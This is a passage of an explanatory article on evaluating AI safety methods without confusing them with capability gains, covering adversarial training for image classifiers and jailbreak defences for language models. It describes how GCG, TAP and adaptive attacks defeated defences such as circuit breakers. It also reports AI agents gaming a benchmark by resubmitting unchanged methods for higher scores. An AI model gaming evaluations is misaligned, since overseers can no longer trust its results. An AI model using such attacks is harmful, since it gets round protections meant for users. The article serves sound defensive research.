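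Running both versions on the same items makes the interval for the difference in their scores much narrower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free gain in precision, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the control in the example scored 76%, treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the 1,000-item interval to about −4.6 to +3.0 percentage points.

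Showing that nothing changed takes more data than many researchers expect. If the method had no effect but the two versions still disagreed on 6.8% of items, researchers would need about 7,100 items for an 80% chance of an interval entirely within one point of zero. With 2.5% disagreement, about 2,600 items would be enough.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Several questions about one passage of text carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. When a model samples its answers at random, averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces the noise. The interval still describes only the two trained models being compared, so to make a claim about the method, researchers should train several copies of each version with different random seeds.

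Using many capability tests also makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent tests and no true change on any, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. Researchers should report all ten results, because a gain in mathematics and a loss in following instructions can offset each other in an average.

### Subtracting the gain that capability would have brought

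If capability did change, researchers can estimate how much of the safety improvement it accounts for:

differential safety gain = change in safety − slope × change in capability.

The slope is how many points safety rises per point of capability among ordinary models. Suppose a method raises anomaly detection by 6 points and classification accuracy by 1 point, and the slope is 0.8. The differential gain is then 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 5.2 points.

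Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had already used this kind of subtraction to test classifiers on unfamiliar photographs in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They fitted a trend through 78 ordinary classifiers, used it to predict each model's accuracy on the unfamiliar photographs from its standard accuracy, and called the excess over that prediction "effective robustness". If the trend is a straight line, the differential safety gain is the treated model's effective robustness minus its control's.

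Taori and colleagues warn that the differential gain can be positive even when a model loses both capability and safety. If a method lowers capability by 10 points and safety by 2, a slope of 0.8 gives a differential gain of −2 + 8 = 6 points. On a test that takes a classifier's worst result among neighbouring video frames, they found that adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet among models with the common ResNet-50 design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. Researchers should therefore always report the change in safety alongside the differential gain.

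The slope comes from a panel of models, so it will be a poor estimate if the panel is too small or its models are too closely related. The trend also may not be a straight line. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than chance, while more accurate ones improve steeply. A single slope would be too steep for the first group and too shallow for the second. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that trends fitted to standard networks also predicted poorly for low-accuracy models on two other sets of images.

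Differences in training data can change which model appears more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. When they predicted robustness from accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models seemed more robust than expected, but when they predicted it from accuracy on YFCC, the ImageNet models did. In each case, the models trained on the other dataset scored low on the reference test, which lowered their predicted robustness and made their actual robustness look high by comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore predict robustness from both accuracies at once. In a similar comparison with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test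 from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem can affect the evaluation of any safety method that adds a new source of training data.

An unreliable slope matters little when capability has barely changed. In the detection example, slopes from 0.4 to 1.2 give a differential gain between 4.8 and 5.6 points. If accuracy had risen by 10 points and detection by 12, the same slopes would give a gain between 0 and 8 points. In that case, a second control is more useful than a better trend line. Researchers can raise the base model's accuracy by the same amount through ordinary training and measure how safety changes.

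### Why a defence has to face adaptive attacks

Capability tests usually measure average performance, but a claim of robustness is about the worst an attacker can do. When one attack fails, another may still succeed, so the attack success rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a system is. With a weak enough attack, that bound is close to zero for any defence.

Real attackers can see what a defence blocks and try something else. In an adaptive attack, a person or program uses whatever is known about the defence to try inputs, sees how close each came to working, then rewrites the promising ones and tries again. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak. A fixed list of old attacks tests only whether the defence stops attacks that its designers could have studied beforehand.

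Attacks can succeed much more often when they are adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

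The undefended control also needs to be tested by an adaptive attacker with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time, so "1%" and "63%" can describe the same system. Plotting success against the number of attempts helps to expose a weak test. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, an attacker with more attempts would do better. If the attack barely works on the undefended control, its failure against the defence is very little evidence that the defence works.

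### Refusals, broken answers and unreliable judges

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) addresses this problem for encoded requests by including harmless ones, both encoded and in plain text. If a model refuses 99% of harmless requests when they are encoded and 10% when they are in plain text, it is mostly reacting to the encoding, whereas a plain-text refusal rate of 95% would mean the encoding changed little. Similarly, measuring whether a safety method causes over-refusal requires testing the treated model and the control on the same harmless requests.

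Some apparent refusals are faults in the experiment. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdrew a 42% refusal rate from an earlier draft because that draft had counted failures of the model provider's service as refusals.

Broken answers can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* counted answers as refusals when they only repeated the request, which made an incapable model look careful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite error. Llama Guard labelled many of the single-character answers from their ARC-trained models unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. After this training, Qwen-4B's harmfulness was 48.7% with LoRA alone and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, but some of that difference may be because the SafeLoRA model gave fewer broken answers. The researchers recommend always measuring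 perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is under a separate language model, because high perplexity often indicates incoherent output.

Even when the same judge scores both versions, the comparison can be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. If both versions give harmful help in 10% of cases, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 5% of the first version's safe answers and 20% of the second's, the measured rates will be 14.5% and 28%. A simple check is to run the judge on answers to harmless requests, where every flag is a false positive. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports no attack success rate because its jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of these answers.

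Judges that check only for refusal also exaggerate what attacks achieve. Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable, so it may comply with a harmful request but produce nothing useful. It is better to record separately whether the model refused, whether its answer makes sense, and whether the answer would help someone do harm. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that judges that followed a more structured procedure tended to agree better with people.

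Even when a model's answers are coherent, whether it appears safer can depend on the choice of safety test. After training on GSM8K, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama-8B was much less harmful than its base model on one set of harmful questions and more harmful on another. They tested four models of at most eight billion parameters, so their results don't show how common such reversals are in larger systems. The results do suggest using at least two safety tests and two judges before claiming a small improvement.

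### Choosing the best version on the test itself

Researchers usually try many versions of a method and report the one that scored highest, which biases the result upward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their headline results have this bias, since each is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods had no effect and each score had a standard error of one point, the best would appear to improve safety by about 2.6 points. Some of their AI agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score, which the researchers treated as cheating and excluded.

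To avoid fitting a method to its test, researchers usually develop it on one set of items, choose the final version on a second, and evaluate that version once on a third. Chen and colleagues gave their agents scores on three to five safety benchmarks for each failure and kept another hidden. They used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, and ran the final test with simulated conversations that they had not used to make any choice. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A method that does much better on the items used to develop it than on fresh ones has probably been fitted to those items. The final adaptive attack on a defence should therefore come from people who did not help to tune it.

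## Training image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It labels none of them correctly after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The main defence is adversarial training, or training on attacked images. This lowers accuracy on clean images, and researchers have disputed since 2018 whether the loss is unavoidable. If it is, adversarial training cannot raise capability as measured by clean accuracy, but it might if the loss comes from too little data or poor training.

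### The inner search and the outer update

Early adversarial training used a one-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the allowed changes were large, networks trained this way learned to handle those particular images and had no robustness to a stronger attack. They proposed training against the worst change that an attacker could make:

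min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker adds δ to the image, and each entry of δ can be at most ε in size. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) without maximising the loss over δ.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, one round of training goes like this:

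1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change of at most 8 to each pixel value.
2. Work out how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8 from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images have had seven moves.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

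A pixel with an original value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, where it stays. Each move takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with seven moves takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, although different weights would have led the attacker to different images. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, so the case for the method is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that attacks using the same gradient information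 will seldom find a much higher loss, though it can't rule out a rare exception.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they learned the task well with ordinary training.

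### Setting the price with TRADES

The 2017 objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the error under attack into two parts: ordinary mistakes on clean images, and images that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

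min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The network's output for the clean image x is f(x), and x′ is an attacked version of x within ε of it. L(f(x), y) penalises wrong answers on clean images. L(f(x), f(x′)) penalises any difference between the clean and attacked outputs. It doesn't depend on the correct label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. Many later papers, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), call the weight β instead of 1/λ. That paper measures the difference as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

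Raising the weight 1/λ trades clean accuracy for robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a small network on CIFAR-10:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increases robustness by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 6.0 points of robustness. Two methods compared at one setting each may therefore differ only because their designers chose different points on a similar trade-off curve, so a fair comparison runs each at several weights. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

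### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a simple artificial task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Many weak features are each drawn at random with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

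With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one has the right sign about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. But if an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, the mean moves to −0.03 times the label and the same classifier is almost always wrong. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 barely affects it.

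The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p),

where δ is now the clean error rate. To see why, consider inputs whose reliable feature suggests −1 while the weak features suggest +1. Without an attack, the true label is +1 and the reliable feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. After an attack, such inputs are mostly disguised examples of −1 whose reliable feature is right, as it is in 95% of cases. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A classifier with 1% clean error can answer −1 on at most a fifth of these inputs, since they make up 5% of clean cases. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, which matches the formula: 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with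 or without the attack.

More data would not help here, because the conflict is in the task itself. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that classifying photographs does not involve this conflict. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212. A typical attack moves each pixel by 0.031, far less than half that distance. The other datasets also had more than enough separation, once the researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

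Yang and colleagues then proved that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. Changing an image of a dog by less than r leaves it less than r from the dogs and more than r from every other class. In the artificial task, the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value, so the classes overlap and the theorem doesn't apply.

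The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, not just to those in a training set, and the theorem does not show how to learn these distances. Separation is also easy to achieve under this measure of distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a large difference in just one puts two images far apart, even if both show dogs. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given benchmark and that networks might still depend on fragile features. So the two groups agree that current training loses accuracy, but disagree about whether better training could avoid this.

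Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that training is part of the problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images, so its robustness generalised poorly. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With a TRADES weight of 6, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 84.7%. Dropout did not improve robustness in every case, and clean accuracy stayed about nine points below that of ordinary training.

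*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises another objection to the artificial task, which is that its attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. Once the attacker has shifted all the weak features, an observer who knew every probability in the task would also choose the other label, so it seems odd to call a classifier fragile for doing the same. The same problem later appeared in real photographs.

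### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench scores classifiers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. These include improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that network after training. Two other entries, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, combine a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one.

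| CIFAR-10 entry | Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS | 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The last column includes results from adaptive attacks. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to its extra operation lowered its score to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

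Developers can now avoid some of the accuracy loss by combining classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench is a single robust network with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a combined classifier, gets 83.08% and 41.80%, so it gives up less than one point of robustness for nearly eight points of clean accuracy. Developers still have to trade robustness for clean accuracy, but on much better terms than adjusting the TRADES weight alone would allow.

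Neither list has an entry from 2025 or 2026. Leaderboards can lag behind research because they include only submitted results, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10.

The leading model's loss of accuracy depends on what it is compared with. It is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, but Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the safety tax about six points. *VanillaBench* (2026), which was designed to measure this loss, compares RobustBench models with the median of the ten most accurate ordinary classifiers. It also collects published accuracies for ordinary networks of the same designs. A stricter control would train the leading model's design in the ordinary way on the same images, including the 300 million synthetic ones.

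Adversarial training does very well on the differential safety gain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary classifiers to below 10% accuracy, so greater accuracy predicts little robustness and most of the 73.71 points count as a differential gain. However, the gain covers only one kind of attack, and Yang and colleagues warn that small pixel changes are a small part of what an attacker could do. For example, someone who can put a sticker on a road sign isn't limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

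### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why CIFAR-10, which researchers often treat as a toy problem, remained unsolved under attack. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic images from seven versions of image generators. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, mostly measured under attack, from the size of the network and the quantity and quality of the data. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, one of the formulas is

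loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. As N and D grow, A/N^α and B/D^β shrink towards zero, but E remains. With less realistic images, both B and E are larger.

According to the formulas, the previous best model was too large and had been trained on too few images. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the previous best. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% result.

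The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and then level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Reaching about that level, which is also the researchers' estimate of human performance, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Training the leading classifier took a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends roughly a billion times beyond the largest run. It is also based on only one dataset and one family of network designs. The practical conclusion, that scaling current methods will not solve the problem, requires a much less precise prediction than the 90% figure does.

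To find out whether the remaining errors were due to the network, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading classifier got wrong. On average, the people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

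The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. They kept an image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier, because the attack had turned an image of a horse, say, into a fairly clear image of something else. Without the invalid images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Some of the human improvement is automatic, since the rule removes images that people got wrong.

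The three raters were all from the research team, so the sample is small and not quite neutral. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the 90% figure does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may also be partly luck, because the images came from attacks on a classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy, and attacks on a more robust one might produce a different share of invalid images. Still, a small sample is enough to show that some attacked images no longer match their labels.

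This affects how we should interpret the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because two existing photographs of different classes may be far apart in pixel values even when a small change to one of them produces an image that people place in the other class. A classifier that scored 100% under AutoAttack could exist, as the theorem implies, but it would have to keep answering "horse" for images in which people see a deer. Some robustness at this attack size is therefore undesirable, and training hard enough for it may teach the network the wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images.

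### When robustness research also raises capability

Progress on RobustBench came largely from resources that are useful well beyond safety. In 2021, a standard large network design trained with a million synthetic images had 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy. By 2023, the same design trained with 50 million images from a better generator had 93.25% and 70.69%. These classifiers were still slightly less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network, so the extra data recovered some of the accuracy lost to robust training but did not push capability to a new high. But pursuing robustness this way gives researchers a reason to build better image generators and more efficient training methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues name both among the things that would help most.

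Robustness research on ImageNet also draws on ordinary progress in network design and pretraining. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that minor changes to network design and the training scheme made a significant difference to robustness. The change with the largest effect was using a few convolutional layers, which process overlapping areas of an image, in place of the first layer, which cuts the image into patches. This improved robustness to the kind of attack used in training and, even more, to kinds not used in training. The networks also started from strong pretrained versions, so advances in ordinary pretraining could lead to more robust classifiers.

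Training on adversarial examples can also raise accuracy directly. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images served as extra data. With more training images, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvProp, which trains one network on clean and attacked images together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network using their typical mean and spread, so separating them keeps the unusual statistics of attacked images from disturbing the handling of clean ones. The rest of the network learns from both kinds of image. After training, developers discard the layers for attacked images.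 With EfficientNet-B7, one of the most accurate networks of its time, AdvProp raised accuracy on the whole of ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also raised accuracy by seven points on ImageNet-A, where accuracy closely follows ordinary accuracy across classifiers. AdvProp uses the same inner search as adversarial training, but its purpose and main result are a more capable classifier.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took networks trained on ImageNet with and without adversarial training and reused them on twelve other image datasets. They either froze the network and trained only a new final layer, or retrained all the weights. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better on the new datasets, especially when frozen. The best strength of adversarial training varied by dataset. Whether these networks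 show a safety tax or a capabilities externality therefore depends on whether capability is measured by ImageNet accuracy or by performance on new tasks.

Early on, RobustBench cited better transfer and generalisation as reasons to study robustness to small pixel changes. There is little public evidence that either gain has lasted in practice. AdvProp added less than a percentage point of accuracy and took several times the usual training compute, and developers have since gained much more from larger datasets and from pretraining on images with captions. The transfer experiments compared networks trained only on ImageNet, so they don't show whether adversarial training would improve a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images.

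## Protecting language models against hostile prompts

An attacker in the standard image tests can change each pixel only slightly, but someone attacking a language model can type anything. The attacker usually wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers can train the model on attacks, change how it represents harmful content internally, or place separate classifiers around it without changing its weights. These defences have very different effects on capability.

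### Training on attacks

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Adversarial training also teaches it to refuse jailbreak prompts found by an attack algorithm. Finding these prompts is harder than attacking images because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be adjusted slightly the way pixel values can. The algorithm has to try replacing tokens, so producing a single training prompt can take many runs of the model.

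*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the small open model Mistral 7B: one with only ordinary refusal training, and R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG attacks. GCG succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests against the ordinary model and 7.8% against R2D2. R2D2 was much less protected against TAP, an attack in which another language model rewords the requests. TAP succeeded on 85.8% of requests against the ordinary model and 68.7% against R2D2.

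R2D2 also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions in conversation. Zou and colleagues describe the fall as over 8%, but their reported scores, 7.60 for the ordinary model and 6.00 for R2D2, show a fall of 21%. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, R2D2 averaged 61.2, which is 4.2 points below the ordinary model's 65.4. About 3.5 of those points come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. R2D2 did slightly better than the ordinary model on MMLU.

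These differences may not all be due to adversarial training. Zou and colleagues note that R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), so it and the model they compared it with may have had different starting models. The fixed-model test would require comparing R2D2 with its own starting model after the same further training without the attacks.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through words by perturbing the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. Its objective resembles the one for images:

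min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ].

Here h(x) stands for the activations that prompt x produces in a chosen layer, δ is a perturbation of limited size, and y is the answer the developer wants. Because activations are continuous, the search can follow gradients and takes little compute. One perturbation may also represent many prompts with similar effects. However, some perturbations correspond to no prompt that anyone could write, and training against those could reduce capability without stopping any real attack.

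### The two loss terms of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues propose circuit breakers, a method that needs no attacks during training. They reason that many different prompts might lead a model to write bomb instructions, but the model has to represent much the same content internally while it writes them. If training disrupts that representation, the attacker's choice of prompt should matter less.

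The training uses two sets of text. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful answers written by a language model without safety training. The *retain set* contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for some models, examples of proper refusals. A model that refuses well rarely represents a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the harmful request and keep only the answer.

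At each training step, both the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and the copy under training process the same texts. Write r(x) for the original's representation of text x and r′(x) for the copy's. For a harmful text s and a retained text h, the two losses are:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between r(s) and r′(s))

retain loss = length of r(h) − r′(h)

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the original represents a harmful text as (3, 4). If the copy still has (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1. At (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and at (4, −3) it is 0. Turning the representation further doesn't lower the loss, because the formula replaces negative cosines with zero. For a harmless text, the retain loss is √2, or about 1.41, if the representation moves from (3, 4) to (4,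 3), and zero only if it doesn't change.

Training minimises a weighted sum in which the weights shift over time. At step t of T, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss.

For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, α was 10 and T was 150. The two weights were therefore 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only LoRA's small added weights, which took 20 minutes on one chip. The trained model needs no more computation to run than the original. When it starts to produce harmful content, it may refuse or its output may turn into nonsense.

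The retain loss protects capability only as far as the retain set represents it, so an ability that none of those texts uses can still change. The choice of texts also involves a trade-off between safety and capability. When Zou and colleagues left refusal examples out of Llama's retain set, the model became more robust but less capable.

### What circuit breakers cost

Attack success in this table is the average over direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The last column is the share of 500 harmless requests that each model refused.

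| Model | MT-Bench | Average of six tests | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7% | 2.0% |
| R2D2 | 6.00 | 61.2 | 31.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8% | 6.2% |

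Circuit breakers lowered MT-Bench scores and the six-test averages by less than 1% of their original values. Individual test scores changed more, with HellaSwag falling by about two points on both models and Mistral's GSM8K score rising by 1.2. The clearest drawback is that Llama refused 31 of the 500 harmless requests, up from 11.

The method also worked on a model that accepts images. Under a PGD attack on the image, compliance with harmful requests fell from 91.0% to 14.3%, while the score on a test of multimodal understanding went from 34.7 to 34.2. The method doesn't solve the robustness problem for image classifiers, because circuit breakers block content that a model should never produce and, as Zou and colleagues point out, no class label is harmful in itself.

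Cygnet, a version of Llama that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling a model's representations, did gain capability. Its average on the six tests rose from 68.8 to 71.9, and its average attack success was 0.8%. Zou and colleagues present it as evidence that developers can improve safety and capability together. Under the framework of Hendrycks and Mazeika, the 3.1-point rise is a capabilities externality, although Hendrycks is also an author of the circuit-breaker paper. Circuit breakers alone slightly lowered Llama's average, so the rise probably comes from the other methods. Most of the safety gain still seems to be achievable without added capability, because circuit breakers alone cut attack success to 3.8%.

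The robustness results have held up less well than the capability results. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested both models with a stronger evaluation and reached a 100% attack success rate, though they consider the setting relevant mainly to models whose weights are public. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences in October 2025, including circuit breakers, and found none robust to strong adaptive attacks. The fall in attack success from 76.7% to 9.8% therefore applies to the attacks in the original test and doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. The measured loss of capability is more certain because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

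Zou and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to detect harmful output from the model's activations, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the probe flagged any token. At a similar rate of over-refusal, the better of two probes cut the average attack success rate on Mistral across five test conditions from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. However, none of the attackers in this test knew about the probe or tried to evade it.

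### Classifiers around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would be of little use.

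The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests and answers of each kind. Other programs then paraphrase them, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms. They used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway.

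For the main test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, though people often remember them together with these two increases.

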